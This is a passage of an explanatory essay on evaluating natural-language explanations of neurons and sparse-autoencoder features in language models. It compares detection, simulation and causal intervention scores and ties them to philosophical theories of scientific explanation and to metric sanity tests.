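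Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can pick out the intruder, even if nobody can put the pattern into words. This test also helps explain a low detection score, which could mean either that the explanation is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern. If people easily find the intruder but the explanation doesn't help a scorer sort texts, the explanation is probably at fault. If people can't find the intruder either, a better explanation may not exist.

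Intruder tests with language models still need a fairly capable model, so Paulo and Belrose tried a version that takes less compute, in which an embedding model measures whether a new text is closer to the activating examples or to the non-activating ones. Off-the-shelf embedding models did badly, perhaps because they couldn't process the marks around the activating tokens properly, so Paulo and Belrose had to fine-tune one for the task.

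### Relevance, contrast and difference

Philosophers have also argued that explanation involves comparison. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, criticised Hempel's view that an explanation shows why people should have expected an event. In one of his examples, John Jones has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills for a year. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, so it follows with certainty that Jones did not become pregnant. Yet the pills don't explain this, because men who don't take them don't become pregnant either.

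For Salmon, the pills fail because they make no difference to the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives his definition of statistical relevance. Within a group A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if and only if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The pills change the probability of pregnancy among women, but among men it is zero with or without them. We can learn that the pills are irrelevant to men only by comparing men who take them with men who don't.

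The definition applies to features almost unchanged. Let A be all texts, C the texts that the explanation picks out, and B the texts that activate the feature. P(B | A and C) is the explanation's precision, and P(B | A) is the fraction of all texts that activate the feature. The broad explanation matched a rare feature's one activating text in 10,000 and 1% of the others, so its precision was only about 0.01. That is far below the high probability that Hempel required, but about a hundred times the feature's usual rate. On an even mixture of activating and non-activating texts, the explanation's detection score would be about 0.995. Detection with this sampling is therefore closer to Salmon's standard than to Hempel's, and a high score doesn't guarantee high precision on ordinary text.

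Salmon's account also handles Scriven's example of paresis. Untreated syphilis raises the chance of paresis from zero to a small value, and this is enough to make the syphilis relevant.

The court-case explanation of the "v." neuron fails in the same way, because the law is as irrelevant to that neuron as the pills are to Jones. But a simulation score would also reveal the mistake if the texts included boxing posters, so Salmon's argument is a stronger objection to Hempel's theory than to simulation scoring.

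A second philosophical argument is that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. In an example from the philosopher Khalifa, explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than in biology. Bas van Fraassen, who argued for this view in 1980, called the set of alternatives behind a why-question its contrast class.

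In *Making a Difference*, Lipton proposed that explaining a contrast requires a cause that is present where the event happened and has no counterpart where it didn't, a requirement known as the Difference Condition. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but it doesn't explain why India had a famine when other countries with droughts did not. The Indian government's failure to store enough food might explain that. Under the same condition, syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones didn't have syphilis too.

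Different contrasts test different parts of an explanation. The "stop" feature is active on "don't stop" rather than "the bus stop" because of the "don't", and on "don't stop" rather than "don't go" because of the "stop". An explanation that mentions only the word "stop", or only the negation, accounts for just one of these contrasts.

Lipton's theory matches detection only loosely, however, because Lipton requires a difference in causes and detection needs only a reliable sign. Suppose a feature is active on the apostrophe in contractions like "we'll", and someone explains it as "informal writing". A scorer could use this explanation to sort many texts correctly, since informal texts contain more contractions. But informality, like the barometer's reading, is only a sign and doesn't activate the feature. The feature would be just as active on a contraction in a legal contract, and it would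 be inactive on a casual message without contractions.

Salmon ran into the same difficulty. He originally hoped to account for causes through statistical relevance alone, but different causal arrangements can produce identical statistics. If A causes B and B causes C, the three can have the same statistical relationships as when B causes both A and C. He later gave up on a purely statistical account and based explanation on physical processes and interactions.

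Better-chosen texts can bring detection closer to what Lipton wanted. He compared contrastive explanation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which two cases share every possible cause except one. Lipton argued that an investigator would ideally compare a case with the same case as it would have been without the event. Nobody can do this for Smith, so investigators compare him with Jones. Researchers studying a network can come much closer to the ideal by changing "don't stop" to "do stop", leaving every other word alone and running the model again. EleutherAI suggested edits of this kind for future work, such as replacing an activating word with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature. These experiments would show what in the text causes the activation, but not the activation's effects.

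### Strength, position and the choice of alternatives

Yes-or-no tests ignore the strength of an activation, which is the most obvious complaint about them. Paulo and Belrose found that a stronger activation doesn't simply mean more of the same thing, so a short explanation may convey little about strength anyway. This answers the complaint only in part, because anyone who wants to run a network on predicted activations still needs to predict their strength.

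A yes-or-no test also needs a line between active and inactive. Training sets most feature activations to exactly zero, which provides that line. Many neurons are rarely at exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold, and their choice affects the score. The classifier view therefore suits features much better than neurons. Paulo and colleagues improved the neurons' scores by counting only the most active neurons at each token, but they still scored well below the features.

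Another complaint is that a scorer can classify a text correctly without identifying which token activates the feature. Fuzzing is meant to address this, but it didn't work well in EleutherAI's first experiments. On individual features, detection and fuzzing mostly agreed on activating texts, but the scorer failed to recognise wrongly marked ones. The researchers suspected that the task was too hard for it. A high fuzzing score is therefore reassuring only if the scorer also rejected wrongly marked texts.

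The hardest problem is that the score depends on which non-activating texts the scorer sees. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only after a negation, and one non-activating text in 500 contains "stop" without one. A random sample of 20 non-activating texts would have a 96% chance of containing none of these, in which case the explanation "the word 'stop'" would get a perfect score despite being too broad. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and get weaker as autoencoders grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

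Defenders of the discriminative standard can reply that explanations in general depend on what is being compared. In Lipton's example, a drought is a good explanation of why a famine happened this year rather than in other years, but a poor explanation of why it happened in this country rather than in other dry ones. The drought still explains something. Likewise, a detection score of 0.95 against random texts shows that an explanation helps account for why a feature is active on certain texts rather than on random ones, but not whether it accounts for why the feature is active on those texts rather than on very similar ones. Simulation scores also depend on the choice of texts, as the boxing posters showed.

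This reply defends the standard, but it also means a score has little meaning unless researchers report the alternatives they used. Finding good alternatives is also a practical problem. EleutherAI tried using texts that activate a feature's neighbours, the features whose directions are most similar to its own, as counterexamples. It put the results in an appendix because the method didn't yet fully account for features that are active together.

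## The case for requiring causal tests as well

Even with well-chosen counterexamples, simulation and detection scores only compare an explanation with a unit's activations. They don't measure how the rest of the network uses those activations. Researchers who require causal tests therefore also change the unit as the network runs and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the explanation.

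### Encoded and used

A unit encodes a concept if someone could tell from its activation whether the concept is present. The network uses that information only if its later computation depends on it. For example, the warmth of a parked car's bonnet encodes how recently someone drove the car, but cooling the bonnet won't change how the car drives.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* took this distinction from earlier work by Antverg and Belinkov and applied it to editing. If a neuron encodes a concept but the model doesn't use that encoding, changing the neuron won't change the model's behaviour, however accurate the explanation is.

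Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Following Harding, they hold that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern correlates with the property, removing the information makes the model worse at its task, and inserting the pattern can make the model mistake an input for one that has the property. Simulation and detection scores provide evidence only about the first condition. Under the third, if the pets neuron represents pets, copying its activation from a picture of a dog into the network while it processes a picture of a bridge should make the network more likely to treat the bridge as a pet.

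### What would have happened otherwise

The philosophical case for causal tests draws most on James Woodward's work. Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation shows that an event was to be expected and also lets people work out how the event would have changed under different conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the example of a long, straight wire with an even electric charge. The strength of the field around it is

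E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Anyone with this formula can answer questions about other cases: twice the charge would double the field, and twice the distance would halve it. Painting the wire a different colour would change nothing, so the colour doesn't belong in the explanation. Neither do John Jones's birth control pills, because he would have avoided pregnancy without them.

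On this account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, or at least its probability. The intervention must affect E only through C. A barometer's reading therefore doesn't cause a storm, because pushing the needle down wouldn't start one.

Causal claims also have a range over which they hold. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a point. An explanation of a unit could likewise hold for modest changes to the unit's activation and fail for extreme ones.

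However, Woodward's account doesn't by itself favour a unit's effects over its causes. The explanation "full stops" lets us answer some questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the neuron would have been active without the full stop, but none about the model's output. People who require causal tests therefore also have to assume that an explanation should cover what the network does, not just why one of its parts is active.

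### Does the part belong to the mechanism?

The philosopher Carl Craver supplied a test for parts in 2007, based on the way biologists experiment. When someone touches the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, it backs away. To find out whether a sensory neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism behind this, biologists can do three things:

- touch the worm and record whether the neuron fires;
- disable the neuron, touch the worm and see whether it still reverses;
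- stimulate the neuron without touching the worm and see whether it reverses.

Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part. He meant this as sufficient evidence, not a requirement. For example, a worm with a backup neuron might reverse normally after losing ALML, even though ALML usually causes the reversal.

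In a language model, the text corresponds to the touch and the output to the reversal. Simulation and detection scores correspond only to the recording. Ablation scoring, which puts simulated activations into a running network, partly corresponds to the other two.

Critics objected that nobody can intervene on a whole separately from its parts, so it makes no sense to treat the worm's behaviour as a cause of the neuron's activity. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) by revising the test to check whether the neuron's activity lies causally between the touch and the reversal. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that this removes the confusion. The dispute matters less for neural networks, where researchers can supply a text, change one unit and read the output without intervening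 on the whole.

The revision added a condition that matters a great deal for networks. The activity that experimenters force on a part must be of the same kind, and in the same range, as its natural activity. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster. Violent enough stimulation could kill ALML, but no amount of brushing would, so the neuron's death is not part of an explanation of how worms respond to being brushed.

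### Swapping one year for another

An interchange intervention is a causal test of what a unit carries. Instead of switching the unit off, researchers give it the activation it has on a different text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates the method with a neuron whose explanation is "years":

1. Choose a task that the model always gets right and whose answer depends on the concept. Here, the model has to continue "The year after Y is" with the next year.
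2. Run the model on a source text, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation, z.
3. Run the model on a base text, "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to z. Let everything else run as usual.
4. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year to the rest of the network, the model should answer 2001. If it answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

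In symbols, the explanation passes on a pair of texts if

τ(M[a ← z](b)) = τ(M(s))

M(s) is the whole model's state on the source text s, and M[a ← z](b) is its state on the base text b when neuron a is set to z. The function τ picks out the model's answer. The explanation's score is the share of pairs for which the two sides are equal.

A swap is more informative than switching the neuron off, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering 2024, but few would make it answer 2001.

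The researchers ran the test on GPT-2 XL, using the explanations OpenAI had published earlier in 2023. They chose six common concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time and plural endings. These covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. Each concept had two tasks, each with 256 pairs of texts. In one of the number tasks, the model had to continue "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" with the distance in kilometres.

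Since a concept may be spread across many neurons, the researchers swapped groups of them, from the top 1% of a ranking up to all of the neurons. They compared a random ranking, one based on GPT-4's explanations and their scores, and one based directly on the activations. The last ranking started with the neurons that were most active on the concept's tokens and least active on other tokens.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, so an engineer would usually have gained little by using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit. The number neurons had more effect than random ones, but far less than the neurons chosen by activation.

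The activation ranking found neurons that mattered, even though it involved no interventions and amounted to a discriminative test of each neuron. In the first layer, the top 20% of this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping every neuron. So the experiment is strong evidence against the explanations, but much weaker evidence against using activations to identify what a network relies on.

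The result also counts against treating the single neuron as the unit to explain. The researchers found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the answer, and even the most efficient groups contained hundreds of neurons. A correct explanation of one neuron could fail this test because the network needs many neurons to represent the concept.

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and the explanations from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models or explanations. Shone and Dunlap's 2026 steering experiments gave much more favorable results for neurons, although they chose neurons partly by each neuron's contribution to the output. Other later work has found problems with both activation-based scores and interventions as tests.

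### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

If explanation scores measured how well researchers understand what a model has learned, they should be poor for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on the Pythia family of language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models.)

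They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model, using 100 million tokens for each autoencoder. The versions differed in their layers and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. They then had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 random features from each autoencoder, and scored the explanations by fuzzing and detection. The last column gives the fuzzing result for the largest model.

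| Version | Layers | Embeddings | Fuzzing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned | well above chance |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | random | learned | overlap with trained |
| Fully randomised | random | random | overlap with trained |
| Before training | initial values | initial values | overlap with trained |
| Control | learned | new random noise for every token | near chance |

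In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result from *Towards Monosemanticity*, where scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

Random networks can do so well because they still treat each word consistently. The word "papers" starts from the same vector every time, so a feature can be active on that word and little else. In the largest model before training, one feature was active on "papers" in texts about abrasive papers, proofreading and a driver's documents. The explanation "the word 'papers'" would be correct and would easily score well. In the control, the same word starts from a different vector each time, so the explainer has no pattern to find.

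Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, counted over its most strongly activating texts. H is zero if the feature is active on only one token. In the trained models, H rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the randomised models it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

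A high average score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Researchers who claim it has should also report the score for a randomised copy of the model.

The study supports causal tests indirectly, by showing that a feature can be easy to explain in a network that does nothing useful with it. The explanations of the random networks' features weren't necessarily wrong, since a feature of a random network can be active on "papers". The study also didn't show that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly deny claiming this. Nor did it show that researchers need interventions to tell random networks from trained ones, because H can distinguish them from activations alone.

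### More than one virtue

Passing a causal test might not be enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies networks' internal workings, by the explanations it seeks. These have four properties:

- They are model-level, which means that they concern the network itself and not the software around it.
- They are ontic, which means that they refer to things that really exist inside the network.
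- They are causal-mechanistic, which means that they trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps.
- They are falsifiable, which means that they yield predictions that could turn out wrong.

The explanation "mentions of court cases" is falsifiable but far from causal-mechanistic. It links a text to an activation, but omits both the steps between them and the activation's effect on the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require more of an explanation than the right output. They consider it faithful to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes match the network's activations at each layer.

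Researchers still have to choose among the explanations that qualify by having these properties. To help them choose, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), collects virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science. The paper includes accuracy on known data but gives most weight to simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they wrote the explanation.

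An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where P(x | E) is the probability of the observed data x under the explanation, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. Every extra clause has to make the data probable enough to pay for its own length. Take the neuron that is active on the "v." between any two names. Someone who first explained it by court cases might patch the explanation after seeing a boxing poster: "the 'v.' in names of court cases and on boxing posters". The patched version fits everything seen so far, but "the 'v.' between two names" fits it just as well with fewer words. It is also more fruitful, because it would still work on a poster for a chess match.

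This example needs no intervention, so part of the framework also applies to the predictive and discriminative standards. Simulation and detection scores reward accuracy. They also reward fruitfulness if the test texts are new and varied enough, but they don't penalise long explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do consider causes when they rate whole methods. They rate sparse autoencoders as only moderately causal-mechanistic, because the activations of some features could be almost anything with little effect on the model's performance. Circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a task together, get a better rating because researchers test them by intervening. None of the four methods they compare does well at finding general laws of neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi based these ratings on their own judgement, using a rubric, and other researchers might rate the methods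 differently.

### How interventions go wrong

Causal tests assume that a network with an altered unit still works in its usual way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that this assumption can easily fail. Suppose a model's activation vectors have two entries and always lie within a circle of radius r around zero. One text gives the vector (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first entry of the first vector with the second entry of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each entry is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues proved that if researchers make enough swaps, some will produce vectors outside the region where the model's activations naturally lie, unless that region is a box lined up with the axes.

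They found such departures in real models with three common methods, including replacing activation vectors with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers' computations. Others make the network produce the expected answer through a computation it doesn't normally use.

One of their examples is a three-neuron network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Inputs from class A activate the first neuron or the second, but never the third. The researchers took the average difference between the two classes and added it to an input from class B. The network switched its answer to A, but only because the third neuron became active. A researcher who saw only the answer would have concluded that the experiment had reproduced the network's normal way of recognising A.

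To see how often this matters, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions and could switch the pathways off to see which interventions had relied on them. The worst results came from distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a direction in the activation vectors along which swaps produce the expected answers. One task was to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In models where the planted pathways were easily visible, they supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of the method's successes on this task.

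Interventions can also mislead researchers about where information lies. Liu and Chen kept the search out of the part of the activation vector that carried the information. The search still produced successes, mostly through the planted pathways, and so pointed to the wrong place. Measuring an altered vector's distance from the nearest natural ones did not catch these cases, and did worse than chance on the "he" or "she" task.

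It is less clear how common such pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one restricted form of the search. Liu and Chen treat the Qwen cases as candidates. Their check can also miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range but their combination is unusual.

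The danger therefore seems greatest when a program searches for an intervention that works. Swapping a unit chosen in advance, as in the year test, gives the method far fewer chances to find a hidden route. But an activation that is normal on its own can be abnormal in combination with the other activations around it, so Craver's matching condition should apply to combinations of activations as well as to single ones.

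A causal test that finds no effect can mislead too. The network may have backup parts, like the worm with a spare neuron, or the test may use the wrong task. For example, a neuron that doesn't affect which year the model predicts next might still help it compare two dates.

### Several explanations can pass

Two different explanations can also pass the same causal test. In the year test, replacing 2023 with 2000 would produce 2001 whether the neuron carries only years or numbers in general. If it carries numbers in general, the explanation "years" would pass despite being too narrow. Testing the neuron on miles and kilometres would reveal the mistake, so causal tests need near misses as much as detection does.

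The problem gets worse for explanations of whole mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied how the same model solves an algorithmic task and gave apparently valid explanations with incompatible mechanisms. Grant and colleagues also cite a theoretical worry from Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough translation between a network's activations and the steps of a proposed algorithm can match any network to any algorithm. Passing the test would then show only that the translation was flexible.

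This is one reason to judge explanations by several virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's preferred method, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a program that proves a minimum level of accuracy for the model. A better explanation should prove a higher minimum with less computation, so researchers can rank explanations that all look plausible. In 2025, however, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees from this method for much larger models.

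### When a description is enough

Some people don't need to know what a unit does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on how the reader wants to use it. Someone who wants a guarantee about a model's behaviour needs far more detail than someone who wants to make a crude change to it, and a curious scientist may want something else. They also say that their definition identifies one kind of research and doesn't imply that other kinds are useless.

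A librarian who uses a feature to find legal documents in an archive needs it to be active on legal documents and inactive on the rest. It doesn't matter to her whether the model uses the feature, and she would lose a good tool if a causal standard rejected "legal documents" as an explanation. She does need to know what else can activate the feature.

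## Why the two kinds of score disagree

When OpenAI had GPT-4 explain GPT-2's neurons, Leo Gao, a member of the team, found a neuron that is active at the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still got a high simulation score. Bills and colleagues credit Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. A later OpenAI paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), attributed the problem to the score depending too much on recall.

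EleutherAI's "stop" example doesn't show that the two standards disagree, because the explanation "the word 'stop'" also does well in detection against random texts. The two standards might give much the same results if researchers applied them to the same examples.

### One explanation, six scores

Suppose a unit activates on 100 tokens out of a million, always at the same strength, and each of these tokens is a "stop" that follows "don't". "Stop" occurs 1,000 times in all, so the explanation "the word 'stop'" picks out all 100 activating tokens and 900 on which the unit is inactive.

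| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100 / 100 | 1 |
| Precision | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 2 × 0.10 × 1 / (0.10 + 1) | 0.18 |
| Correlation over all tokens | see below | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy against random tokens | (1 + 0.9991) / 2 | above 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy against other uses of "stop" | (1 + 0) / 2 | 0.50 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy, used in detection scoring, averages the accuracy on the two groups.

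Changing only the choice of non-activating tokens takes the explanation's balanced accuracy from almost perfect to no better than guessing. If a fraction q of those tokens are uses of "stop", the balanced accuracy is 1 − q/2, so a researcher could get any score from 0.5 to 1 by choosing q. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) makes the general point that balanced accuracy can't detect poor precision when one class is much rarer than the other.

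Real explanations often fail the harder comparison. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant fraction of explanations couldn't distinguish between features with similar directions.

A score against near misses can also mislead. "The word 'stop'" gets 0.5, the same as a blank explanation, even though it narrows a million tokens down to 1,000. The score also ignores how common the near misses are. If "stop" occurred without "don't" only 10 times, instead of 900, the explanation's precision would be 100/110, or 0.91, but its score against near misses would still be 0.5. Near misses are useful for finding what kind of mistake an explanation leads to, but we need precision to measure how often that mistake happens in ordinary text.

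The correlation over all tokens is low because it counts every false alarm at its natural frequency. With h hits, f false alarms, m misses and c correct rejections, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables is

r = (hc − fm) / √[(h + f)(h + m)(c + f)(c + m)]

For a rare unit, c is enormous. Dividing the top and bottom by c leaves several fractions with c underneath, and these shrink towards zero as c grows. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proved that the result is

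r → h / √[(h + f)(h + m)] = √(precision × recall)

In the "stop" case this is √(0.10 × 1), or 0.32. Ecologists had noticed the same limit earlier, when they measured how often two species occur together. An ecologist comparing two meadow flowers doesn't want the result to change when the data also includes swamps where neither grows.

If a unit rarely fires, and fires at nearly the same strength each time, the correlation over all tokens measures how well the explanation separates tokens where the unit fires from tokens where it doesn't. The predictive standard and F1 then both give the explanation "the word 'stop'" a poor score. Its high scores come from scoring it on samples rather than on all tokens.

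### When strength makes the difference

A disagreement of another kind remains even when researchers score every token. An explanation that says exactly when a rare unit is active, but not how strongly, captures only part of the variance. That share can be written as

1 / (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the non-zero activations divided by their mean. Suppose the unit has an activation of 1 on 90 tokens and 10 on another ten. The mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so CV is 1.42. The explanation has perfect precision, recall and detection scores, but it captures 33% of the variance, and its correlation with the real activations is √0.33, or 0.58.

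Now compare it with an explanation that covers only the ten strongest activations.

| Tokens the explanation picks out | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 active tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| only the ten strongest | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.96 |

The two standards now rank the explanations in opposite orders. Both scores use every token, so a difference in samples can't explain the disagreement. Someone who cares most about the unit's large contributions to later layers has reason to prefer the narrow explanation, but the complete one is better for learning what can activate the unit at all. An explanation that described the weak and strong cases separately would serve both purposes, though it may be hard to fit into a sentence or two.

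The two cases can share a formula. If a yes-or-no explanation covers a rare unit's strong and weak activations equally well, then

r² ≈ (precision × recall) / (1 + CV²)

The numerator depends on which tokens the explanation picks out, and the denominator depends on how much the unit's activations vary in strength. When the activations are fairly even, the denominator is close to 1 and the choice of standard matters little. It matters a great deal when a unit has a few very strong activations and many weak ones.

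### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues treat any test of an explanation as a comparison between two lists. One contains the unit's activation on each input, and the other contains labels for whether each input fits the explanation. Tests differ in where the labels come from (such as people, a language model or an existing dataset), whether they cover whole texts or single tokens, which inputs are used, and which metric, or formula, turns the two lists into a score. Tests from 19 earlier studies fit this description.

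Either list can be treated as the truth, and swapping their roles swaps precision and recall, as it did for the lie detector. This has caused some confusion in the literature. For example, a 2015 study used "precision" for what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall. F1 and correlation are the same either way.

Two tests check which metrics can be trusted by making correct labels worse on purpose. The missing-labels test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding false ones at random, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases, and a metric passed a test if the drop was at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. The tests covered real units from image and language models, as well as idealised units that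 were active at different rates.

This table shows, for some of the 18 metrics, the percentage of real units whose score fell.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | yes |
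| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |

AUC, which surprisal and embedding scores use, is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. Intersection over union divides the number of cases that both fit the explanation and activate the unit by the number that do either. AUPRC summarises how precision changes with recall as the threshold moves. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first, so it is sensitive to adding a constant to every activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1, cosine similarity became almost useless, although the next layer of a network could easily compensate for the shift.

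Only the five metrics marked "yes" passed. They include correlation, which belongs to the predictive standard, and F1, which belongs to the discriminative one. The metrics that failed the extra-labels test include the top-and-random correlation that OpenAI used, the balanced accuracy behind detection scores, and AUC. Researchers using either standard therefore have a sound metric available, but they have mostly used unsound ones.

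Rarity is the main reason for the failures. If a unit is active on a share γ of inputs, doubling the labels of a perfect explanation lowers its balanced accuracy by

γ / (2(1 − γ))

Extra labels lower balanced accuracy by 0.056 for a unit that is active on a tenth of inputs, but by only 0.00005, too little to notice, for one that is active on one input in 10,000. F1 falls by a third in both cases. Top-and-random correlation, like balanced accuracy, is less sensitive to extra labels when units are active less often. In simulations, extra labels lowered it noticeably 93% of the time for units active on a tenth of inputs, 23% of the time at one in 100, and 0.1% of the time at one in 10,000.

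Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing these tests is necessary for a good metric but not sufficient. The missing-labels test deletes labels at random, from strong and weak activations alike. Deleting only the labels for the 90 weak activations in the earlier example would raise the correlation from 0.58 to 0.96. Correlation can therefore pass the test and still give some explanations a higher score for being narrow.

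The extra labels are artificial too. In one image model, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced them with real broader categories from the WordNet dictionary. Balanced accuracy then fell for 65% of neurons, compared with none when the labels were random. The same five metrics still pass, and they call the results essentially identical, but overly broad explanations seem somewhat easier to catch in practice than in the random test, perhaps because a real category one step up may often contain far more than twice as many images.

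They also compared the metrics on units whose function they already knew, mostly neurons in the last layer of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept and measured how reliably each metric ranked the correct pairings highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0. Correlation over all inputs averaged 0.88, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. They think correlation beat F1 because F1 reduces activations to active or inactive, which discards information. Balanced accuracy probably came close to F1 because most of the wrong concepts were very different from the correct ones. These results are modest evidence for judging explanations by how well they predict activation strength, since last-layer neurons may be unlike the hidden units that researchers most want to explain.

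### What a top-and-random sample hides

OpenAI's simulation score is a correlation, and correlation passes both tests. The explanation of the "don't stop" neuron got a high score because of the sample of excerpts used. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, OpenAI computed each score on ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random.

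Suppose each excerpt has 64 tokens, and each of the five strongest contains one "don't stop" and no other "stop". The random excerpts have 320 tokens in total. At the frequencies in the first example, there is about a 75% chance that none of these is a "stop" without "don't". In that case, a simulator given the explanation "the word 'stop'" would predict every activation correctly and score 1. If there were one such "stop", five of the simulator's six positive predictions would still be right, and the score would be about √(5/6), or 0.91. Over all million tokens, the score is 0.32. The sample scores are higher because activating tokens are almost 80 times as common in the sample as in the full text, which makes false alarms rare relative to correct predictions.

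*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* makes this argument with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". If a fraction n of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of 1,000, that chance is about 0.5%. The explanation would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of the years it picks out don't activate the neuron.

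The researchers then checked how often real explanations have this fault. They randomly chose 300 of OpenAI's explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence, and the researchers tested whether the neuron was active. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

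Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Pairing the same explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the explanations contained information. But the neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between the simulation scores and F1 to top-and-random sampling, which makes correlation behave more like recall. That accounts well for the precision of 0.64, which means that more than a third of the cases that fit the explanations didn't activate the neurons, but not for the recall of 0.50, because a score that favours recall should have filtered out explanations that miss half of the activating cases.

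Activation strength is the more likely reason for the low recall. The audit treated a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, so the weakest activations counted as much as the strongest. Simulation scores depend mostly on the strongest activations, as with the explanation that had a correlation of 0.96 but a recall of 0.10. The audit therefore shows both kinds of disagreement, and better sampling would remove only one of them.

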